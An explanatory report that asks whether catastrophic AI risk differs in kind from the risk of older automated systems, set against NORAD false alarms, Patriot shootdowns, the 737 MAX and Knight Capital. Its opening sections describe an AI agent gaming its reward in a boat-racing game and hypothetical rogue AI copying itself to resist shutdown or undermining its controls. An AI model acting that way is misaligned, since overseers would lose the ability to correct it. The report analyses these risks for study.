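# Does catastrophic risk from AI differ in kind from the risk of other automated systems?

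## What the question asks

An automated system is a machine or program that senses, decides or acts without a person performing each step. Examples include autopilots, railway signals and missile-warning computers, and some automated systems have nearly caused disasters. Many researchers warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could also cause catastrophes, up to human extinction. They disagree about whether this is a larger version of the older danger or a different kind of danger, and the answer affects which safeguards are worth building first.

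Two cases illustrate the contrast. In 1979 and 1980, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, reported Soviet missile attacks that were not happening. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, trained an AI agent (a program that chooses its own actions step by step) to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how the agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set its own boat on fire and never finished the race, yet it scored more points than it could have by following the course. Nothing in the program had broken. The agent learned to collect points because the researchers had rewarded points, although they wanted it to race.

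The difference that matters for the comparison is what started the trouble, not that the boat endangered nobody while a false report of nuclear attack might have endangered everybody.

### The terms

AI is itself an automated system in the broad sense, so "other automated systems" will mean the older sort, whose behaviour engineers wrote down as rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned scientific review, explains that AI models learn to accomplish tasks from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions. During training on very large amounts of data, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the model's simple processing units when the model makes a mistake. Engineers can't look up the rule behind a given answer because none of them wrote it.

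Advanced AI is a narrower term than AI. It means trained systems that can pursue goals over many steps, across many fields, at or above the level of skilled people. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out the approach of the company Google DeepMind, use a stricter mark: a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

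Authors also measure damage differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples of catastrophic harm. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve the word for harms that reach about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people, though they count everyone affected and not only the dead. This report uses the lower threshold and calls harm on the scale of millions of deaths a catastrophe. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects, and Hendrycks and colleagues include a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. The two differ in more than scale, because survivors of a catastrophe can study what went wrong and build something safer, whereas humanity cannot learn from an existential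 one, as Grey and Segerie observe.

### Source, route and damage

The source of a risk is what starts the chain of events, the route is the path those events take, and the damage is the harm that results. People often conflate the three when they argue about AI. Nuclear war shows why they should be distinguished, because the damage would be much the same whatever started the war, but the possible causes have little in common.

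A faulty warning computer could start a nuclear war, and so could a frightened crew with no computer involved. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that in October 1962 US warships dropped low-explosive depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine that was out of radio contact. Its captain and political officer both consented to launching a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and persuaded the captain not to fire. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse the risks of the most capable AI, adds a third possibility in its list of AI catastrophes: unauthorised control of weapons systems, including nuclear arsenals.

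Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe how a catastrophe could begin with every AI system working as intended. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. Suppose AI lets one state process surveillance data well enough to track another's missiles and submarines. The other state may then fear losing its forces in a first strike, and in a crisis it would be under pressure to escalate before that happens. AI would have raised the risk of war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

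A safeguard that stops one of these may not stop the others. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that a human always make the decision to launch. That rule keeps a warning computer from launching because of its own error. It would not have helped on the submarine, where humans were making the decision, and it does not address Zwetsloot and Dafoe's fear.

"Loss of control" is also a later step in the chain, although people often speak of it as a source. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for several ways this could happen: AI systems may undermine the controls on them, people may deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or AI may gain economic, cultural and governmental influence so gradually that no single event marks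 the change.

### Accident, misuse and misalignment

Three words cover most of the sources of risk that people discuss. Hendrycks and colleagues report an example of each, and all three examples depend on the reward that training pushes a system to increase.

The accident happened at OpenAI, where researchers were training a system to write helpful, uplifting text. While tidying the code, they flipped the sign of the reward by mistake, and overnight the system began producing hate-filled and sexually explicit text. Misuse is making such a change on purpose to do harm. In 2022 researchers altered a system for designing new drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. These were researchers, not terrorists, but the case shows how small a change a terrorist would need. Misalignment is when a system pursues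 something other than what its developer or user intended, as with the racing boat. Nobody had flipped the sign of its reward, which worked exactly as written, but the agent learned the wrong aim from it.

The categories are harder to separate than the examples suggest. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define an accident as any harm that comes from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, which would include the boat. Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misalignment by what the AI knows. If an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line without knowing that the line needed maintenance, they call it a mistake. They call an AI misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They concede that this relies on a very broad notion of knowing, and it isn't obvious how the boat would be classified.

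The word "accident" can also fairly describe the final failure while leaving out the competitive pressure that led to it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

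### One list, old and new sources

Hendrycks and colleagues include competition among their four sources of catastrophic AI risk. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. In an AI race, competition pushes companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems. Organisational risks are accidents that arise from complex systems and the organisations that run them. Rogue AIs pursue goals against human interests.

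Many of these risks have precedents. For malicious use, the authors cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose members killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995. For organisational risks, they cite the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters. They say that malicious actors, competitive pressure and organisational failure are common to many high-risk technologies, and they call only rogue AI "a unique risk". A reader can therefore accept the whole list, find all of it alarming, and still deny that AI risk differs in kind if they doubt that rogue AI is unique.

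Even that entry is partly familiar. The authors say one cause of rogue behaviour is proxy gaming, which means scoring well on a stand-in measure while missing the real goal. People do this too. When French officials in Hanoi paid a reward for rat tails in 1902, residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. The authors consider resistance to be new. An AI system with goals of its own might make backup copies of itself in case someone shut it down, whereas an oil spill is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it.

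Other classifications group these risks differently, and an author who decides where to put loss of control is already taking a position on the question. Bengio and colleagues list it under malfunctions, with fabricated information and flawed code. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes because they think the two need different remedies. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as something that makes misuse, misalignment and society-wide risks more likely and more severe, rather than as a separate category.

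### What "different in kind" can mean

The phrase has at least three meanings, and one can accept any of them while rejecting the others.

Differing in kind can mean failing by a different mechanism. A warning computer fails because a part breaks or because a rule does not fit the situation, and the fault stays in place until someone finds it. An advanced AI system that concealed its fault from inspectors, or acted to keep itself running, would fail in a different way.

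A difference in kind can mean a different kind of evidence about how likely the harm is. For ordinary equipment, engineers can count failures. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for some AI risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks that depend on future capabilities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which uses incident records up to August 2026, model tests and expert judgement, likewise concludes that evidence and severity differ from one major risk to the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports evidence about particular abilities that could contribute to loss of control, but none that current systems can cause a full loss of control. According to *Dark Speculation*, each class of catastrophe may have its own loss distribution, the curve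 that gives the probability of every size of loss, and nobody knows the spread of that curve or how much probability lies at its extreme end. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers cannot wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them.

To "differ in kind" can also mean to need different safeguards. Where no adversary is involved, Shah and colleagues expect testing and other standard safety engineering to reduce the risk drastically. They want to counter misuse by keeping dangerous abilities from people who would do harm with them, and misalignment by improving oversight during training and adding measures that still work if the training fails. These remedies can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people give them, plausibly increase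 the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully carries out its users' wishes would also do so for a terrorist.

The three meanings don't always go together. There have been no full-scale nuclear wars from which to calculate a frequency, so the evidence is poor there too, even when the source of the risk is as ordinary as a broken part. Misuse of AI combines an old mechanism, a malicious person, with new safeguards such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. The mechanism of misalignment is allegedly new, but Shah and colleagues borrow much of their second line of defence from computer security, treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does.

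One set of authors can answer both yes and no. On whether AI progress will come in sudden jumps, they cite the researcher Katja Grace, who is not convinced by the arguments that AI is fundamentally different in character from other technologies, but does not think they have been decisively refuted. On misalignment, they name the AI itself as the adversary. These answers are consistent because how a technology improves is a separate matter from how it fails.

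Deciding that the risks are the same in kind would not settle how much to worry about AI, because a large enough difference in degree can deserve the same response as a difference in kind. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they assume that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people who could make one. If AI assistance multiplied that number by a hundred, the chance would, on their assumption, also rise a hundredfold, even though the source of the harm and the route to it would be the same. The assumption is crude because it treats newcomers as being as likely to attack as experts, but even a much smaller increase would matter more than many new mechanisms of harm.

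Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, go further and object to building a research field around such distinctions. They find that some researchers confine AI safety to catastrophes from future systems, which marginalizes work on bias and privacy, and that others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes theoretical work on why an AI agent might seek resources. They would judge each project by the harm it prevents. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing which source of harm a project addresses and whether existing methods already deal with it, so it still requires comparing AI with other automated systems.

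There are three competing views on this question. The first is that AI fails as other complex systems do, through small faults that combine inside organisations under pressure. The second is that advanced AI is a new kind of hazard because it may act against the people trying to correct it. The third is that AI matters most inside systems that are already dangerous, such as nuclear forces. People who hold these views disagree about whether an AI system works against its own safeguards, whether recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that makes better AI) removes the limits that contain other failures, and whether people can learn about the risk from failures and quantify it. Anyone who answers no to the first two questions and yes to the third has little reason to call AI a new kind of hazard.

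## How false alarms and control errors happened, and what stopped them

Investigators have reconstructed several failures of older automated systems in detail, and these failures give a baseline for judging what would be new about AI. Three of the six cases below were false warnings of nuclear attack, and each time people recognised the error before anyone fired. In the other three, missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, flight-control software crashed two airliners, and a trading program nearly bankrupted its owner.

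### NORAD, November 1979

NORAD's task was to warn American and Canadian leaders of a missile attack while they could still respond. A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine could take less. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an inquiry by two US senators, describes the system's two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile.

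Different kinds of sensors make different mistakes. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble the rocket heat that satellites detect, and in 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. Whatever misleads a heat sensor is unlikely to mislead a radar at the same moment, so officers could use one to check the other. The check took time because the radars would pick up land-based missiles several minutes after the satellites did. It was also routine, and duty officers conferred thousands of times in 1979 and 1980 about readings that turned out not to be attacks.

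NORAD's computers, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, combined the readings and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon, a backup site in Maryland and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack.

Early press reports, based on Pentagon briefings, said that a staff member had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. NORAD was using the computers that ran its live warning system to test software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the regular warning display. The false alarm therefore came from how NORAD ran its tests rather than from one person's mistake. NORAD's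 own officers had recognised that testing on live computers was a problem and had asked for a separate computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

Nobody established exactly how the data crossed over. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether human error, computer error or both had caused it.

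NORAD alerted its interceptor force, and ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, also took off, without the president or the defence secretary on board. The Archive also links this alarm to a story told by Robert Gates, a former White House official. According to Gates, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

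Gates heard this second-hand from Brzezinski. NORAD's officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. If both accounts are right, the White House heard about the warning well before it heard that NORAD doubted it.

NORAD then got its separate test site. It cost $16 million and let engineers run simulated attacks away from the live computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office.

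### NORAD, June 1980

The next alarms began in a routine test of the communication lines. NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts so they could tell whether their links were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Then a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages failed, and 2s began to replace some of the zeros at random.

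This was dangerous because only the zeros in the missile count distinguished a line test from a report of nuclear attack. A single wrong digit, changing 000 to 002 or 200, turned a test into an attack report. If the test message had contained no space for a missile count, the same fault could have looked like nothing worse than a bad line.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes what followed. The count at SAC jumped to 200 and reached 2,020 six minutes after the first false display. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's display also began to show 200 missiles, and soon it showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

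By then, SAC's crews had gone to their bombers and tankers and started the engines. Their duty officer had standing instructions to alert them at any indication of attack, because aircraft still on the ground when missiles arrived would be lost. At the Pentagon, the duty officer called a conference of senior commanders, mainly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Calling the conference automatically triggered other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. NORAD's own screen, which received its data by a different route, had shown nothing unusual throughout. NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

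Every command post nevertheless concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons. The satellites and radars had detected no missiles, and the command posts could see this because some sensor readings bypassed the faulty equipment. The numbers also changed in ways that made no sense as a sequence of launches. The displays differed between posts, although a real attack would have looked the same at all of them.

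The fault was harder to fix than to recognise. It had already appeared for six seconds on 28 May, too briefly for anyone to act. After 3 June, NORAD installed a program to catch a recurrence and ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error. The error came back on 6 June, the new program failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Engineers concluded that the chip was responsible, but NORAD could not make it fail in later tests.

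NORAD changed the line test to a format that carried no missile numbers. It added software to compare each outgoing message with its source data, and a screen that showed its staff what the other posts were receiving. SAC changed its instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer would compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings before sending crews to their aircraft.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

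The Soviet Union had its own satellites watching American missile fields for the heat of a launch. On 26 September 1983 they reported one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the bunker near Moscow that received the satellite data, and his superiors relied on him to judge whether the warning was real. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were very bad.

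Petrov reported a malfunction. He later said that an attack with five missiles made no sense when the United States had more than a thousand, and that he distrusted the system because it had only recently entered service. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, but this was weak evidence at first, because radar cannot detect missiles beyond the horizon and real ones would have taken minutes to come into range. He had to decide before radar could settle the question. The alarm is usually attributed to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that made it look like rocket exhaust. Engineers later revised the system to check its readings against a satellite in a different orbit.

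Petrov kept a confirmed report of attack from reaching his superiors at a time when they might have believed it. Popular versions of the story often credit him alone with preventing a nuclear war, but he could not launch missiles himself, and the officers above him might also have doubted the warning. The Soviet Union published no inquiry comparable to the American ones, so much of this account rests on what Petrov and a few other officers said years later. Perimeter, the semi-automatic launch system the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s, may have relied less on judgement like his.

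### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

NORAD's officers could take a few minutes to check a doubtful warning against other evidence. Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries had much less time in the Iraq war of 2003. Their job was to shoot down ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The crews had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

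In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fired only if an operator approved, while in automatic mode it fired unless an operator intervened. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard. That earlier system was built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few other objects could be mistaken for them. Patriot worked lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

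On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a series of failures. The computer's criteria for such a missile were very broad because programmers had based them on every type in the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not answering, most likely because of a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. A second, unencrypted identification signal might have saved the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The missing equipment also left the battery's crew with a poor picture of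 the air traffic around them.

The crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The investigators thought a short delay would probably have prevented the deaths, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had acted within existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

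Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before a battery could fire. On 2 April Patriot missiles nonetheless destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In Hawley's account, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the battalion's command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so readying the launchers caused them to fire. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile but found the F/A-18 instead.

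Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two Patriot batteries separately mistook the aircraft for a missile, that each report made the operators more confident in the other, and that the command centre ordered the launch. The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. If Central Command's account is right, the crews did cross-check, but they compared two systems of the same type, which could make the same mistake. The satellite and radar used at NORAD were much less likely to both make the same mistake.

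Nothing stopped either shot, but the shootdowns ended after the Air Force, which had operational control, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The order also made the batteries nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for crews to request approval, though Iraq fired no more of them. The British recommended an identification check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail. The US Army increased oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classification. Hawley says the training remained too short, and that crews in later tests still made the same sort of error when events departed from the script.

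The Army had already faced some of these problems in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, Patriot computers at first made the firing decisions. Signals from jamming equipment, airport radars and other sources produced false targets, and units switched to manual firing. Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but he found that success against Iraqi missiles had made the Army too confident to listen.

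### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. A program called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, compensated by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on measurements of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

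In October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a reading about 20 degrees too high, and the flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots used their switches to raise it, the software paused for a few seconds and then pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The previous evening, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the crew of flight 610 did not find this remedy.

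Boeing and the US regulator then told pilots how to use the cut-off switches. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches after another false sensor reading, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 people in total.

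Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors, which the original design did not do, and to stay inactive when they disagree. Two sensors of the same type are still a weaker check than a satellite and a radar. Boeing also made MCAS act only once each time it detects a steep angle, and never push harder than pilots can counter with the control column. The US regulator cleared the revised aircraft to fly in November 2020.

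### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American firm that executed share trades for other brokers, began using new code in the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that a technician had installed the code on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a trading function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, which still ran the old code, the setting switched on that function.

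That function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but an earlier software change had disconnected the part that kept count, so the function kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into some four million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Knight's systems had sent automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but they weren't set up as alarms and nobody acted on them.

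The staff first suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made things worse because those servers began running the old function too. They eventually stopped the program. Knight survived that week only because other firms put in $400 million, and a competitor took it over the following year. The Commission fined Knight $12 million for lacking controls that would have blocked the orders, and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its safeguards.

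### What the failures had in common

None of these systems had an aim of its own. The chip at NORAD was not trying to start a war, and Knight's program did not benefit from its trades.

The faults also did not adapt when people responded. NORAD could look for its error by recreating the conditions of 3 June, because a faulty circuit behaves the same whether or not engineers are watching. Knight's losses grew when staff intervened, but only because they had misdiagnosed the problem and spread it to more servers. The 737 MAX comes closest to an exception, since its pilots were in effect fighting the software, but MCAS did not change its behavior to get around them. It applied the same rule each time to the same false reading, and it had no other way to move the tail once the Lion Air crew of the previous evening had cut the power.

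People who stopped a failure usually had evidence from outside the faulty part, enough time to use it, or authority to act on their doubts. NORAD's officers had all three. Petrov had authority but had to judge before good evidence arrived, and the Patriot crews had a minute to decide and had learned to trust their computer. Knight's staff could have shut the program down at any point but did not know what was wrong, and by the time they shut it down, the firm had already lost the money. After the crashes and the shootdowns, regulators and senior commanders, who could withdraw the whole system from use, finally intervened.

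### Did the warning system work?

People disagree about how reassuring the false nuclear alarms are. Hart and Goldwater concluded that during the June alarms "in a real sense the total system worked properly". The electronics produced wrong information, people recognised it as wrong, and nobody took an irreversible step. In their view, the United States was nowhere near launching a nuclear attack, and starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution because many more decisions were needed before the crews could use weapons.

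Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, disagreed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He regarded the alarms as "normal accidents", Charles Perrow's term for accidents in which small failures combine in unforeseen ways. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the outcome depended partly on timing. If the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, officers might have been more nervous and launched bombers, or done worse. He also thought the alarms exposed deeper faults in the design of the command system, which officials avoided confronting by blaming a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape.

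The coincidence he feared was plausible. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the first June alarm, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one initially looked as if it might reach the United States. Senior officers held a threat conference. Had the chip failed that day, the sensors would have been detecting real launches, and the best evidence that the numbers were false would have been much weaker. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" even after the officers had identified the error, and asked whether the officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first.

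The evidence on design also favours Sagan, though his charge against officials goes a little too far, since the Pentagon did name "faulty message design" alongside the chip as a cause of the June alarms. Brown privately told Carter in the US Department of Defense memo that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation very serious. GAO attributed the failures of both years to procedural errors and a lack of software checks on outgoing warnings, which are faults of organisation and design. GAO separately testified that the Air Force had accepted a deficient computer system in September 1979, two months before the first of these alarms, and blamed the system's development problems mainly on poor planning and management.

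Hart and Goldwater are persuasive about what happened on two days in June. Sagan was asking whether the same safeguards would have held on a worse day, which nobody can test. But the officers' good judgement depended on direct sensor readings, which were also part of the design. The Americans also could not control how the Soviet Union reacted. In 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to take off and raise their own alert. A defence official would not rule it out, and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. GAO testified in 1985 that false alarms had continued after NORAD's repairs.

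## The view that AI fails as other complex systems do

Sagan took the idea of a normal accident from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the partial meltdown of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. People who think AI will fail for the same reasons as older technology usually start from Perrow's theory. Some of them expect AI to produce disasters much as nuclear plants have, and others expect ordinary engineering and regulation to contain the danger, as they largely have in aviation. Both groups can explain what could go wrong without assuming that AI has aims of its own.

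### Perrow's theory

The accident at Three Mile Island began with a leaking seal in the water-cooling system. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that moisture from the leak reached an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but their water could not get through because someone had left a valve closed. A repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut down automatically, but its core kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to let out steam, as it should have, but it stuck open, and its indicator light also failed.

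All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms, found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

Perrow thought that interactive complexity and tight coupling made such accidents possible. A system is interactively complex when its parts affect one another in ways that its operators cannot foresee or directly observe, as when a leak in one system stopped the pumps in another. It is tightly coupled when there is no slack between its parts, so that a failure spreads from one part to the next before anyone can understand it and step in.

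The two properties vary independently, which gives four combinations. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, give an example of each:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Rail transport | Nuclear plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities |

Perrow expected unavoidable accidents only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that they have little slack. A university is complex, but if a professor falls ill there is time to find a replacement. A railway is tightly coupled, but its failures tend to follow a sequence that engineers can predict.

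Perrow argued that better management could not remove the risks of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because the two properties make opposite demands. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that a tightly coupled system needs central authority because a small mishap can escalate quickly, while a complex system needs people on the spot who understand it and are free to respond. Perrow concluded that society must live with the risks of such systems, shut the systems down or radically redesign them.

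An accident is "unavoidable" here in the sense that it becomes very likely given enough chances. Scharre illustrates this with the Patriot missile batteries in Iraq. The US Army had 60 of them there while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. If each chance carries an independent probability p of a mistake, the probability of at least one mistake in n chances is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million and n is three million, this probability is about 95%.

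This calculation applies to any machine that can fail, however simple, so it can't establish Perrow's theory by itself. His distinctive claim is that engineers can't work out p beforehand, because they don't know which combinations of small faults are dangerous. The theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. Scharre accepts that nuclear power and space travel have become safer since the 1970s. A plant that melts down once in ten years and one that melts down once in ten thousand years would both fit Perrow's account, but only the first would be a reason to close the industry.

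### AI on Perrow's grid

Maas (2018) argues in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. These applications are complex because nobody can fully explain a trained system's behaviour. When it gives a wrong answer, the cause may be a faulty sensor, biased training data or an attacker's input, and the operators may be unable to tell which. Many are also tightly coupled. Systems that trade shares or defend computer networks, for example, act too fast for a supervisor to intervene.

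Safeguards can make matters worse. A program that monitors an AI system, or shuts it down when it crosses a threshold, is one more part that may fail unnoticed or interact unexpectedly with the others. Operators who know it is there may also take more risks. Maas also doubts that people will learn much from near misses. NORAD's officers could investigate the false missiles on their screens, but an AI system may come close to disaster without anyone recognising the signs.

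Maas makes two exceptions. A biased program that advises judges on prison sentences does harm, but courts act on its advice slowly enough for someone to catch an error. In healthcare and transport, everyone wants the system to work safely, which gives them a reason to share what they learn from failures. Neither exception covers a battlefield or a contest between hackers, where speed is an advantage and opponents look for errors to exploit. Maas fears a "flash war" in these settings, in which the systems of rival states escalate a conflict much as trading programs have sometimes crashed a market.

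Bianchi and colleagues were more cautious about the AI of early 2023, which they considered complex but still loosely coupled. Their example of complexity was machine translation. Older programs worked in several steps, and engineers could check the result of each before it reached the next, but now a single neural network does the whole job without these checkpoints. Coupling was still loose because few systems fed one model's output into another, though Bianchi and colleagues expected this to change. Two years later, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) described language models that press buttons on a computer screen and carry out a series of actions to book a journey.

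Bianchi and colleagues add two properties to Perrow's, availability and incompleteness. Availability matters because few organisations can build a nuclear reactor but many can run an AI model, so failures can begin almost anywhere. Incompleteness means that developers release models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy, and often less well outside test conditions, whereas nobody would run a nuclear plant that worked 80% of the time. As a partial remedy, Bianchi and colleagues suggest restoring slack to the system. For example, if a carmaker connects a language model to the brakes and steering, a screen could ask the driver to confirm each operation. The Patriot crews show the weakness of this remedy, since they too had to approve each shot but had learned to trust the computer.

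Scharre, a defence analyst, wrote about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own. He measures the potential damage of a failure by how dangerous the task is and how long the system can run before someone corrects it. Suppose the software that recognises enemy radars begins to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, and after one mistake the person can stop firing. An Israeli Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours but can destroy only one target. An autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking friendly radars until it ran out of ammunition.

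Every other drone of that type would have the same fault, so all of them could make the same mistake. People also make fatal mistakes in war, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake in the same way. When one fault makes many copies of a program fail, it is a common-cause failure. Another example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, where a tsunami more than 40 feet high topped a 30-foot wall and disabled 12 of 13 backup generators.

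Common-cause failure is the best reason to think that an ordinary fault in AI could become a catastrophe. Perrow explains why accidents happen, but their size depends on what people have connected to the system and how many copies they run. Bianchi and colleagues did not expect the AI of their time to cause severe destruction, but they worried that developers would keep connecting models to one another and to critical equipment.

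### Rival explanations of accidents

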